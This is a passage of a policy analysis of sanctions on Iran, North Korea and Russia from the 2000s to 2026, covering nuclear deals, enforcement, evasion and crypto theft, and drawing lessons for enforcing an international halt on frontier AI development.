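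Iran reduced its nuclear programme through negotiated agreements. Under an interim deal of 24 November 2013, it stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and stopped adding centrifuges, in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief. Iran and six world powers reached the final deal in July 2015. It limited Iran to about 5,000 working centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors had continuous access to the main sites. Iran put some 13,000 centrifuges into storage and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. American officials estimated that Iran would then need a year to make enough material for one weapon, up from two or three months.

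The deal also contained an unusual solution to the veto problem that had defeated Baruch's plan in 1946. Imposing UN sanctions normally requires nine votes on the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member. Under a mechanism known as snapback, any party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions, but not to block their return.

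### What brought Iran to the deal

American officials usually credit the sanctions with bringing Iran into negotiations. Iran's economy shrank by roughly 9 per cent in the two years to March 2014, and its negotiators made sanctions relief their top demand. The timing also fits, since American and Iranian officials first met secretly in Oman in July 2012, the month the European oil ban took effect.

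The presidential election of June 2013 is another explanation, but it could not have started the secret talks, which had begun eleven months earlier. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had permitted them, and he had the final say on nuclear policy throughout. The election did give Iran a team that wanted the talks to succeed. Hassan Rouhani, who promised to end Iran's isolation, won just over half the vote, while Saeed Jalili, the chief nuclear negotiator, campaigned on resisting the West and won about 11 per cent. The interim deal followed within six months. The election's effect is hard to separate from that of the sanctions, because Rouhani campaigned against the economic misery they had helped to cause.

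Others point to an American concession on enrichment. In 2005 Iran had offered European governments a limited enrichment programme, beginning with about 3,000 centrifuges, but the Europeans refused because Washington insisted on no enrichment at all. The first meeting in Oman produced nothing. At the second, in March 2013, the Americans said they were willing to explore limited enrichment under strict inspection, and the interim deal included that principle eight months later. The concession explains why talks began to progress after failing for a decade. It does not by itself explain why Iran gave up two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, when it could have accepted the concession and asked for more.

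Research on other cases gives some support to sceptics of sanctions. In a review of *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, Davenport (2025) reports the political scientist George Lopez's finding that very harsh measures against whole sectors such as banking rarely succeed and more often harden a government's resistance. Lopez also finds that when sanctions change a state's behaviour, they usually do so within two and a half years. Iran fits that pattern if the count starts with the central bank law, 23 months before the interim deal, but not if it starts with the 2010 law.

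Most likely, Iran would not have agreed without the concession and would have agreed to less without the sanctions. The period after 2018 is a rough test, because Rouhani was still president and the economic pressure was at least as great, but Washington had withdrawn the concession.

### 2018 to 2025: "maximum pressure" without allies

The deal had already disappointed Iran because, as Davenport puts it, lifting sanctions alone did not bring the tangible benefits Iran expected. Oil exports recovered to more than 2 million barrels a day after January 2016, but large Western banks stayed away. The United States had lifted its secondary sanctions but kept most of its primary ones, so Iranian transactions still could not pass through New York. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to assure them that lawful trade was safe. HSBC's chief legal officer, who had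 once run sanctions policy at the Treasury, publicly declined to resume business with Iran. The fines that had made banks comply with sanctions also made it hard for Washington to deliver the relief it had promised.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. His administration set out twelve demands, which included that Iran end its support for armed groups, withdraw its forces from Syria and curb its missiles, as well as stop enriching uranium entirely. The other parties stayed in the deal. The European Union updated its blocking law, and Britain, France and Germany set up a trade channel called INSTEX, but most large European companies left Iran anyway.

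American pressure damaged Iran's economy with very little help from allied governments. On 5 November 2018 the administration let eight countries go on buying Iranian oil for 180 days if they kept reducing their purchases. According to Katzman (2019), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, it ended these exceptions in May 2019 to bring Iran's oil exports as close to zero as possible. Exports fell below half a million barrels a day, lower than in 2013, when Europe took part in the sanctions. The rial fell from about 60,000 to the dollar in the spring of 2018 to about 300,000 in the autumn of 2020.

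Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year, apparently hoping that Europe could make up for the lost trade, and then began to break them in stages. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level in July 2019, then enriched to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, just after sabotage at its main enrichment plant. Katzman wrote in September 2019 that economic difficulties and other American pressure had led to the first breaches and contributed to Iran's apparent decision to attack shipping in the Gulf. At the time, Iran was refusing to begin talks on a new deal.

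The sanctions did more economic harm than in 2013 and achieved far less. The case cannot show how much of the difference came from the demand for zero enrichment, because the United States had also just abandoned a signed agreement. But it is strong evidence that economic pain alone did not produce the earlier deal.

President Biden tried to restore the agreement. By January 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions*, his administration was still sanctioning companies that broke the existing rules but had not expanded its sanctions powers. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden had no legal power to give. The talks failed that year.

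By 2024 Iran was exporting around 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, about nine-tenths of it to China at a discount. Tankers transferred the oil to other ships at sea, traders relabelled it as coming from another country, and small private refineries in Shandong paid for it in yuan. Many of these refineries had no American business, so the US Treasury had little to threaten them with. Iran moved the money through a shadow banking system of front companies abroad. The Treasury found that many of the people running it had direct ties to sanctioned Iranian banks.

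Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal. By June 2025 it had about 441 kilograms. Under the IAEA's yardstick of 42 kilograms per weapon, this was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

### The return of UN sanctions, and war

Trump restored maximum pressure in February 2025, and new talks began in April. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition remained unknown. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

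Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before their right to do so expired, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. Snapback was designed to stop a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, and it did, but it could not make Russia and China enforce sanctions they considered invalid. When the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, both countries voted against. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), thought the council was unlikely to act. Russia and China also opposed a push to revive the UN committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Kossaify described the committee as paralysed in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*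 (2026).

The currency collapsed in December 2025. Mass protests followed, and the government killed thousands of people to suppress them. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and killed Khamenei on the first day. Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, and in April the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports. A memorandum in June was meant to end the war, and from 22 June Washington waived its sanctions for 60 days, according to Gulf Times' *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (2026). The ceasefire broke down in July, and the Navy resumed its blockade.

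On 24 August the US Treasury announced Operation Economic Outcast. Xinhua's *US threatens 'economic D-Day' sanctions on Iran* (2026) lists the targeted sectors as digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. The Treasury also exposed more third-country firms to secondary sanctions and warned that anyone helping Iran launder money or evade sanctions could lose access to the American financial system.

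After 100 days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that the campaign had "halted the regime's oil trade" and driven the rial to a record low (Shalal 2026, *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working*). By then the United States had sanctioned 1,700 people, companies and vessels since February 2025. Iran was suffering from high inflation and soaring food prices. But warships had been stopping its tankers throughout those 100 days, so the end of the oil trade is weak evidence of what sanctions can do alone. Iran had sold large amounts of oil under sanctions for years before the blockade.

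The Treasury still held back from its strongest threat. *US unveils new sanction intended to strangle Iran's economy* (Wang and Qi, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the first round of listings in August covered companies in China but none of the Chinese financial institutions suspected of handling Iran's oil trade. Cutting off large Chinese banks would also hurt American exporters. Analysts told CBS News (*If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran*) that Iran would probably survive unless Washington imposed meaningful sanctions on China. The experts in Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* thought the campaign could work, but only if Washington carried out its threats.

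None of this had settled the nuclear question by the end of 2026. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that inspectors could not account for the 441 kilograms of enriched uranium, and that Iranian officials rejected proposals to send enriched uranium abroad. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reported that the IAEA had seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran keeps much of the material. In November Trump said the United States did not need a deal.

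The 2015 agreement and the 2025 bombing each greatly reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium. The agreement removed nearly all the enriched uranium and gave inspectors more access. The bombing put more centrifuges out of use than the agreement had, but it left the uranium in unknown condition and ended inspection at the most important sites.

### The demand, the relief and the coalition

Iran made its largest concessions when the demand was narrow. The 2015 deal covered only its nuclear programme and let it keep a small, supervised part of that programme. The twelve demands of 2018 covered most of Iranian foreign policy, and Iran could not be sure of any relief if it met only half of them. Davenport criticises the American habit of tying broad sanctions to several kinds of behaviour at once, because the target cannot tell which concession would end them. Even a narrow demand can become harder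 to accept after years of conflict. Iran accepted a 3.67 per cent ceiling on enrichment in 2015, but in December 2026 its mission in Vienna rejected a 3 per cent ceiling, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026).

A halt regime could follow the example of the 2015 deal by demanding only an end to dangerous training and offering supervised computing for other uses, as MIRI proposes. The target would then keep some capacity. Iran reached 60 per cent enrichment 21 months after it first breached the deal's limits, using knowledge and equipment that the deal had let it keep. An AI project that kept its staff and a supervised data centre might need less time.

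The United States made its promises of sanctions relief less credible when it failed to persuade banks to return to Iran under the deal, and again when it left the deal while Iran was complying. The sanctions on Iran also have so many legal sources that the Congressional Research Service (2020) used two tables to list the laws and executive orders behind them and who could waive or lift each one. David Cortright and Thomas Biersteker, whose work Davenport discusses, suggest adding positive inducements such as investment guarantees. In the AI case, members of the halt could deliver part of the relief themselves by providing computing directly, which would not depend on private banks' willingness to take part.

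Iran provides less clear evidence of how broad a coalition must be. After 2018 the United States did enormous economic damage almost alone, because companies everywhere feared losing access to its market. But a government that hopes to outlast the pressure needs only one large customer, and China's oil purchases gave Iran a reason to wait. In 2012 China had at least cut those purchases to keep its exemption from US sanctions, and both China and Russia had voted for UN sanctions in 2010. Both also negotiated the 2015 deal alongside the United States, so Iran could not expect either of them to offer it better terms. A halt regime that included both the United States and China would have the same advantage against a smaller state.

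## North Korea: weapons built under near-total sanctions

If the Iranian case is a guide, sanctions should be strongest when the United States and China impose them together on a smaller state. They did this to North Korea between 2006 and 2017, when they and Russia voted for ten rounds of UN sanctions, the last of which banned most of North Korea's exports. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon days before the first round and now has about 60 warheads.

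### Banco Delta Asia, 2005 to 2007

American financial pressure on North Korea began before the UN sanctions. On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern". It accused the bank of handling counterfeit dollars and drug money for North Korean customers, and proposed to ban US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for it. The Treasury didn't impose the ban for another 18 months, but the proposal alone led depositors to withdraw about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government took control of the bank and froze about $25 million in some 50 North Korean accounts.

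Other banks in Asia then closed their North Korean accounts, although the Treasury had not accused them. They earned very little from North Korean customers, and they had just seen how quickly an American accusation could ruin a bank. A North Korean official reportedly told American negotiators that the United States had finally found a way to hurt his country.

The pressure also disrupted negotiations. On 19 September, four days after the Treasury's announcement, North Korea agreed in six-nation talks to abandon its nuclear weapons. It soon made the return of the $25 million a condition of continuing, and stayed away from the talks from November 2005 until December 2006. In that time it launched seven missiles and, on 9 October 2006, carried out its first nuclear test. The freeze probably did not cause the test, since North Korea had extracted plutonium in 2003 and announced in early 2005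 that it had nuclear weapons. But it gave North Korea a reason to refuse talks in the year before the test.

In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor at Yongbyon within 60 days, in return for fuel oil and an American promise to settle the dispute over the bank. Washington agreed to release all the money but could not find a bank willing to transfer it. North Korea insisted on a bank transfer, presumably to show other banks that its money was acceptable again. Bank of China declined to take part. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent the money to Russia's central bank, which forwarded it to a small bank in Khabarovsk where North Korea had an account. The reactor shut down in July, three months late.

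American officials disagreed about the lesson. Some thought Washington had given up its best leverage for a shutdown that North Korea reversed within two years. Others thought it had lost a year of diplomacy over $25 million. Both views have some merit. The pressure was strong enough to make North Korea bargain, but it bargained mainly to end the freeze, and it kept its plutonium. The Treasury also frightened banks in a day but could not reassure them for months, much as John Kerry later failed to reassure bankers about Iran. A halt regime would need to line up a willing bank before offering sanctions relief in exchange for a shutdown.

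### Ten resolutions and six nuclear tests

The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea five days after the 2006 nuclear test. It tightened them after each later nuclear test and some missile launches. The table shows the main steps. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, among others, describes the bans from 2016 on.

| Test | Resolution | Main new restrictions |
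|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, October 2006 | 1718, October 2006 | Heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, luxury goods |
| Second, May 2009 | 1874, June 2009 | Nearly all arms exports |
| Third, February 2013 | 2094, March 2013 | Bulk cash, and banking services that could help the weapons programmes |
| Fourth, January 2016 | 2270, March 2016 | Aviation fuel, some coal and iron exports |
| Fifth, September 2016 | 2321, November 2016 | Copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports; a cap on coal |
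| Two intercontinental missiles, July 2017 | 2371, August 2017 | All coal, iron and seafood exports |
| Sixth, September 2017 | 2375, September 2017 | Textile exports, natural gas, new work permits abroad; a cap on oil |
| Intercontinental missile, November 2017 | 2397, December 2017 | Machinery and metal imports; a tighter oil cap; workers abroad to return by December 2019 |

For the first ten years the sanctions mostly covered weapons, luxuries and named companies, and North Korea's trade grew. South Korean estimates show its exports, excluding trade with South Korea, rising from about $0.9 billion in 2006 to about $2.8 billion in 2016. The later resolutions were far broader, and Rathbone and Jeydel, in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*, described them as an attempt to cut a country off from nearly all trade and investment.

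This attempt largely worked. Exports fell to $1.8 billion in 2017 and about $0.24 billion in 2018, a drop of more than 90 per cent in two years. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018. China did most of this damage, because it accounted for around nine-tenths of North Korea's trade. Figures from 2020 on are a weaker guide to the effect of sanctions, because North Korea closed its own border against Covid-19 and cut its trade further than the UN had.

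The export bans also gave North Korea something to bargain for. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex if the United States lifted the main civilian parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017. President Trump wanted more of the nuclear programme in return, and the summit ended without a deal. Bekaj, in *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, also recommends inducements and clear terms, and finds that only two sanctioned states, Libya and South Africa, gave up nuclear weapons programmes voluntarily. The summit partly supports his advice, but clear terms might not have been enough. Each side knew roughly what the other wanted, and Kim was asking for most of the economic relief in exchange for part of the programme.

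North Korea's nuclear arsenal grew roughly sixfold in the decade when trade restrictions were tightest. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the country had about 10 warheads at the start of 2016. By January 2026 the estimate was 60, ten more than a year earlier and 30 more than in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). SIPRI thinks North Korea has enough nuclear material for up to 90. These estimates depend on guesses about how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country makes and how much goes into each warhead, but the arsenal has clearly grown. Sanctions may have kept it smaller than it would otherwise have been.

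### How North Korea replaced the lost income

In 2018 North Korea imported about $2.4 billion more in goods than it exported. It could cover such a gap for a time with reserves and with earnings not counted in trade statistics, but it also developed new sources of income.

North Korean hackers began to concentrate on stealing cryptocurrency around 2017, as sanctions tightened. Cryptocurrencies are digital coins whose ownership is recorded on shared public ledgers, and a thief can move them without going through a bank. On 21 February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai that holds coins for its customers. Five days later the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a group it calls TraderTraitor.

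The FBI says the same group carried out a much larger theft on 29 October 2026, taking about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. That was equal to 22 per cent of North Korea's gross domestic product for 2025, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026).

Because the ledgers are public, investigators can usually measure how much the thieves took. Attribution is harder. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) based its own finding on how the coins moved in the hours after the theft. The main yearly totals come from governments and from companies that trace coins in this way:

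- For 2024, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) gives at least $1.19 billion. The team, set up by 11 governments, counts only thefts that it can attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty, and values the coins at the time of the theft.
- For 2025, Fortune (2026) reported a record $2.02 billion. The monitoring team had counted $1.65 billion by September, and the US State Department later added $400 million, as Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) notes.
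- For 2026, TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counted $7.4 billion by 30 October. Without Binance, the total would be about $1 billion.

Estimates of the long-run total vary more. TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion since 2017, while Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion to suspected North Korean thefts since 2021 alone.

North Korea does not receive the full value of the cryptocurrency its hackers steal. The hackers move the coins through many accounts, exchange them for cryptocurrencies that are harder to freeze, and sell those for ordinary money through brokers, many of them in China, who take a share. The monitoring team found that at least 15 Chinese banks had handled proceeds from theft or computer work. By September 2025, seven months after the Bybit theft, the launderers had converted all the proceeds into ordinary currency.

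The Binance theft showed that an asset freeze can reach only some cryptocurrencies. The companies that issue dollar-pegged coins can freeze them much as a bank freezes an account, and they began to do so within an hour. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million, according to The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026). But bitcoin and ether have no issuer that a government could order to freeze them, and a day later the attackers still held $2.4 billion in such coins. Recovery was much slower than the freezes. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million in early December as the first major recovery.

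**Remote work.** North Koreans also take computing jobs with foreign companies under false identities. The monitoring team found that 1,000 to 1,500 of these workers were in China, six years after the UN's deadline for sending them home. They typically earn between $3,500 and $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). If those ranges are right, the workers in China bring in between $42 million and $180 million a year before expenses. The thefts bring in much more, but this income is steady and doesn't depend on finding a badly protected exchange.

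38 North criticizes the monitoring team for listing many of the workers' payment methods without showing how they connect. Without knowing those connections, governments cannot tell which intermediaries North Korea could easily replace. Governments enforcing an AI halt would have a similar problem if a laboratory rented computing through false customers, because closing one account might only move the work to another.

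Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, North Korea has sold Russia shells and missiles and sent troops. Lee gives an estimate of $22 billion in foreign income from this support. That is hard to reconcile with the monitoring team's finding that theft made up about a third of North Korea's foreign currency income in 2024. If the $1.19 billion stolen that year was a third, total income was about $3.6 billion, of which at most $2.4 billion came from arms and all other sources. Payments may have risen sharply since, or the $22 billion may include oil, food and technology that Russia supplied instead of money.

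On either figure, sanctions no longer restrict North Korea's income as they did in 2018. The monitoring team judges that the country probably earned more foreign currency in 2024 than before the UN expanded its sanctions in 2016 and 2017.

The share of the stolen money that goes to weapons is much less certain. In March 2024 a UN expert panel reported one government's estimate that cyber-theft paid for about 40 per cent of the weapons programmes. The monitoring team names weapons as a main use of the proceeds but also lists construction and consumer goods among the uses of the workers' earnings. Money from one source frees money from another, so even a precise share would mean little. Crude outside estimates usually put the nuclear programme's cost at several hundred million dollars a year. A year of theft could cover that even after the launderers took a large share.

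### How enforcement weakened

China and Russia voted for every UN sanctions resolution on North Korea from 2006 to 2017. China had reasons to limit pressure on North Korea, since a collapse there could send refugees into China and bring American troops closer to its border. But China also disliked the tests, and in 2017 the United States was pressing it hard. Appleton and Frosini credit the resolutions with uniting opposition to the weapons programmes and giving many governments a legal basis for their own sanctions, though the programmes continued.

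That agreement broke down in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed an American proposal for new sanctions after further missile tests. Russia was by then at war in Ukraine and soon began buying North Korean weapons, in breach of UN rules.

In March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the UN's panel of experts, which had reported on violations since 2009. China abstained. The panel ended the following month. Its members had included Chinese and Russian experts, who often contested its findings, but its reports carried the authority of the UN.

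The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to replace the UN Panel of Experts. The team published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second that October. It can use its members' intelligence without negotiating the wording of its reports with Russia, and its findings on theft are detailed. However, it has no UN mandate, and all its members already favour enforcement. North Korea calls it illegal, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. In 2024, some members gave China most of their information about Chinese brokers and companies, but the team still describes North Korean launderers as relying heavily on China.

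The sanctions themselves remain in force and have no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. The panel's mandate needed renewing every year, so one veto was enough to end it. Snapback in the Iran deal was designed to avoid the same problem. A halt regime could protect its inspectors by giving them a permanent mandate that members would have to vote to end, but this would not make members act on what the inspectors found. Relations between China and North Korea have also warmed. The European Conservative's *Expert Analysis Estimates Size of North Korean Nuclear Arsenal* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026 and praised an "invincible friendship".

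### Could theft pay for a frontier AI project?

The table compares the stolen sums with the $38 billion cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data centre. These sums do not subtract frozen funds or launderers' fees.

| Theft | Amount | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|---|
| All thefts in 2024 | $1.19 billion | 3% |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | 4% |
| All thefts in 2025 | $2.02 billion | 5% |
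| All thefts in 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | 19% |
| All thefts since 2017 | $12.8 billion | 34% |

Even a decade of theft at record levels would not have paid for one of the largest data centres. North Korea would also struggle to power it. By South Korean estimates, the country generates about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and such a centre would use around 7.

North Korea could more easily afford smaller projects. The hypothetical run of 10^26 operations would cost about a seventh of what it stole from Bybit, and 20 to 55 of the remote workers together earn enough in a year to pay for a run at MIRI's limit. The thousand chips for that run would fill 125 ordinary servers, which would fit in a few shipping containers.

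### What carries over to AI

North Korea's rulers accepted a poorer country in exchange for weapons that they thought would keep them in power. They could leave most of the hardship to people who could not vote them out. A non-member that saw ASI as a matter of survival might make the same choice. A richer and more open state would have more to lose from isolation, and its voters or business leaders might object sooner. But it would also have more money, more engineers and more customers who could not easily replace what it sold.

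Nuclear weapons and frontier AI have different physical requirements. Nuclear weapons rely on old technology, and North Korea had most of what it needed before its trade collapsed. The Yongbyon reactor, which started up in 1986, follows a British design from the 1950s. The country mines its own uranium, and a warhead needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, which stays usable for decades. AI developers need large numbers of chips that only a few companies can make, and they need new ones regularly to keep up. Nvidia's leading chip of 2020 performs about a third as many operations per second as the H800 of 2023. An old bomb still works, but a non-member AI project would fall further behind the frontier each year if members could stop its supply of chips.

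This advantage would weaken if researchers found ways to train dangerous systems with fewer chips. North Korea's record also suggests that a country could get around a chip embargo by stealing a trained AI model. The monitoring team found that North Korean hackers steal designs from defence companies, and hackers who can steal from large cryptocurrency exchanges might be able to steal a model too. Running a stolen model takes far less computing than training one, although developing it further could take a great deal.

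Timing limits the comparison too. The UN imposed its first sanctions after North Korea had tested a bomb, and its broad trade bans came a decade later. The case is good evidence that it is hard to use sanctions to make a state give up a weapon it already has, but weaker evidence about sanctions that begin before a project succeeds, which is when a halt regime would have to use them. MIRI treats North Korea as an example of a holdout that the world can manage, and so far other states have deterred it from using its weapons. If MIRI is right about ASI, though, members could not rely on deterrence after a non-member had built it.

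## Russia since 2022: frozen reserves and pressure on third-country banks

Western governments threatened Russia with sanctions before it invaded Ukraine, so this case also tests whether a threat can deter. In December 2021, as Russian troops gathered near the border, President Biden warned Vladimir Putin that an invasion would bring stronger economic measures than those of 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. The G7 foreign ministers promised "massive consequences". On 22 February 2022, after Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine, the United States sanctioned two Russian state banks and said it would impose further sanctions if Russia escalated. Russia launched the full invasion two days later.

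The threat of sanctions may have failed to deter Russia because it was vague. Western governments had neither agreed on nor announced their most damaging measure, a freeze of the central bank's reserves. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March 2022 that nobody could have predicted it, and Russia had left about half its reserves where Western governments could freeze them. Putin may also have expected a quick victory and a mild response from Europe, which bought over 40 per cent of its imported gas from Russia. Or he may have wanted Ukraine enough to accept almost any economic damage. This last explanation best fits his decision to keep fighting once he knew how severe the sanctions were, although leaders may find it harder to abandon a war than not to begin one. The fixed penalties in the middle-power draft would make a threat clearer, but they would do little to deter a government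 that had already decided to accept them.

### The reserves and the banks

A central bank keeps much of its foreign reserves as bonds and deposits abroad, and sells them to buy its own currency when the exchange rate falls. Russia had about $640 billion in reserves when it invaded Ukraine. Within four days the United States, the European Union, Britain and others banned dealings with its central bank, which put roughly $300 billion out of its reach.

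Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments, had about €190 billion of the frozen reserves. Its books still show Russia's central bank as the owner, but Euroclear is not allowed to carry out the bank's orders to sell bonds or pay out money. As the bonds mature, cash builds up at Euroclear and earns interest. In 2024 the G7 agreed to use that income to repay $50 billion of loans to Ukraine. The EU had to renew its freeze unanimously every six months until December 2025, when it made the freeze indefinite so that a single government could no longer release the money by voting against renewal. EU leaders still declined to lend the assets to Ukraine and chose to borrow €90 billion for it instead.

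The freeze cut Russia off from a large part of its reserves, but a rise in the price of gold has since offset some of the loss. Russia's official reserves passed $700 billion, a third of them gold, according to bne IntelliNews' *OUTLOOK Russia 2026*. That total still includes the frozen assets. A non-member planning an AI project could learn from this and move its reserves into gold held at home before breaking with the halt regime.

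The EU also ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022. It left Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, connected until June, and Gazprombank for longer, because European companies paid for Russian energy through them. The economist Jiao estimates that the second round cut Russian imports by a further 36.7 per cent. The departure of Western banks had the largest effect, cutting imports from Western countries by 48.8 per cent. Trade with other countries fell less, and in some cases held up.

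### Why Russia avoided a financial collapse

The rouble fell from about 80 to the dollar before the invasion to 120 in March 2022. The central bank more than doubled its key interest rate to 20 per cent, limited withdrawals of foreign cash and restricted transfers abroad. The government made exporters sell 80 per cent of their foreign earnings for roubles. These controls stopped a run on the currency, and by the end of June the rouble was stronger than before the war.

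The controls would have been much harder to sustain without energy income. Western governments feared shortages, so they exempted most energy payments at first, and the war pushed up energy prices. Russia's current-account surplus, roughly its foreign earnings minus its foreign spending, reached about $230 billion in 2022, equal to three-quarters of the frozen reserves.

Russia had also been preparing for sanctions since 2014. It had built its own card network, so ordinary payments inside the country continued when Visa and Mastercard left. It had also built a domestic substitute for SWIFT, kept public debt low and stored its gold at home. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year, but it shrank by about 1.4 per cent.

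The table gives the main figures since then. The growth rates for 2023 to 2025 come from BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The latest inflation and interest rates come from Xinhua's *Russian central bank keeps key rate unchanged at 14 pct* (2026).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP | −1.4% | 4.1% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% (January to September) |
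| Annual inflation at year end | 11.9% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 5.6% | 6.8% (October) |
| Key interest rate at year end | 7.5% | 16% | 21% | 16% | 14% (October) |
| Budget deficit, share of GDP | About 2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.6% | About 3% (estimate for the year) |

Xinhua's *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) reports that Putin gave the 0.8 per cent figure at an investment forum, where he also forecast growth of over 11 per cent across four years. That total is correct for 2023 to 2026, but it leaves out the fall in 2022. Russia's economy ministry put growth in the same nine months at 0.6 per cent, according to BOFIT's *Venäjän tuotanto kasvaa hitaasti valtion menojen mittavista lisäyksistä huolimatta* (2026). The deficits up to 2025 are for the federal budget. BOFIT's figure for 2025 is nearly 4 per cent, presumably because it includes other parts of the state.

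Much of the growth in 2023 and 2024 came from the war. Military spending rose from 3 per cent of GDP in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025, according to *Russia settles for stagnation* by CEPA, a Washington think tank. Shells count towards GDP even though they leave households no better off. By 2026 shortages of workers and factory capacity were limiting what the spending could produce. High interest rates held back civilian companies, and fixed investment in the first half of the year was 10 per cent lower than a year earlier.

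### The threat to foreign banks

For almost two years, banks in China, Turkey and the Gulf could serve most sanctioned Russian companies as long as the payment had no link to the United States. On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order allowing the Treasury to close a foreign bank's American correspondent accounts, or freeze its assets, if it handled a significant transaction for Russia's war industry. The order first covered about 1,200 listed people and companies, according to Koning (2024). In June 2024 the Treasury extended it to more than 4,000, including Sberbank.

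According to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), the Treasury can punish a bank whether it took part "knowingly or unknowingly". Under this rule, careful checks lower the chance of a penalty (*p* in the bank's calculation described earlier) but cannot bring it close to zero. A bank that earns little from Russian customers therefore does best to refuse them all. According to The Bell's *Russian banks squeezed as Washington tightens sanctions*, many banks demanded more documents and increasingly turned down whole kinds of business.

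The first effects appeared within weeks. Turkish banks halted transactions with Russian banks in January 2024 and then slowly reopened payments for a short "green list" of products, according to Moneyness' *The first round of U.S. secondary sanctions on Russia is working* (2024). Several Chinese banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russia in March, and more followed over the summer, as CEPA reported. By May, China's three large state banks were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian companies, according to media reports that BOFIT (2024) collected.

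Switching to yuan protected Russia less than it had hoped, because a Chinese bank that handles yuan payments can still lose its dollar accounts, even though the payments don't pass through New York banks. Using records of individual Russian import transactions, Javorcik, Peeva and Plekhanov (2025) found that the share invoiced in yuan rose by 33 percentage points over 2022 and 2023, so traders were already moving away from dollars before Biden signed the order. They identify the perceived threat of secondary sanctions as one of several causes.

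### What happened to trade

Chinese exports to Russia were about 16 per cent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, the first such fall since mid-2022. The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin's Boasts, U.S. Sanctions Threat Cuts Vital Chinese Exports to Russia* (2024) linked the decline to the threat of US sanctions. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by roughly a fifth over the year. Koning cites The Bell's analysis of customs figures, which showed that imports from some countries had fallen by a third since the start of 2024.

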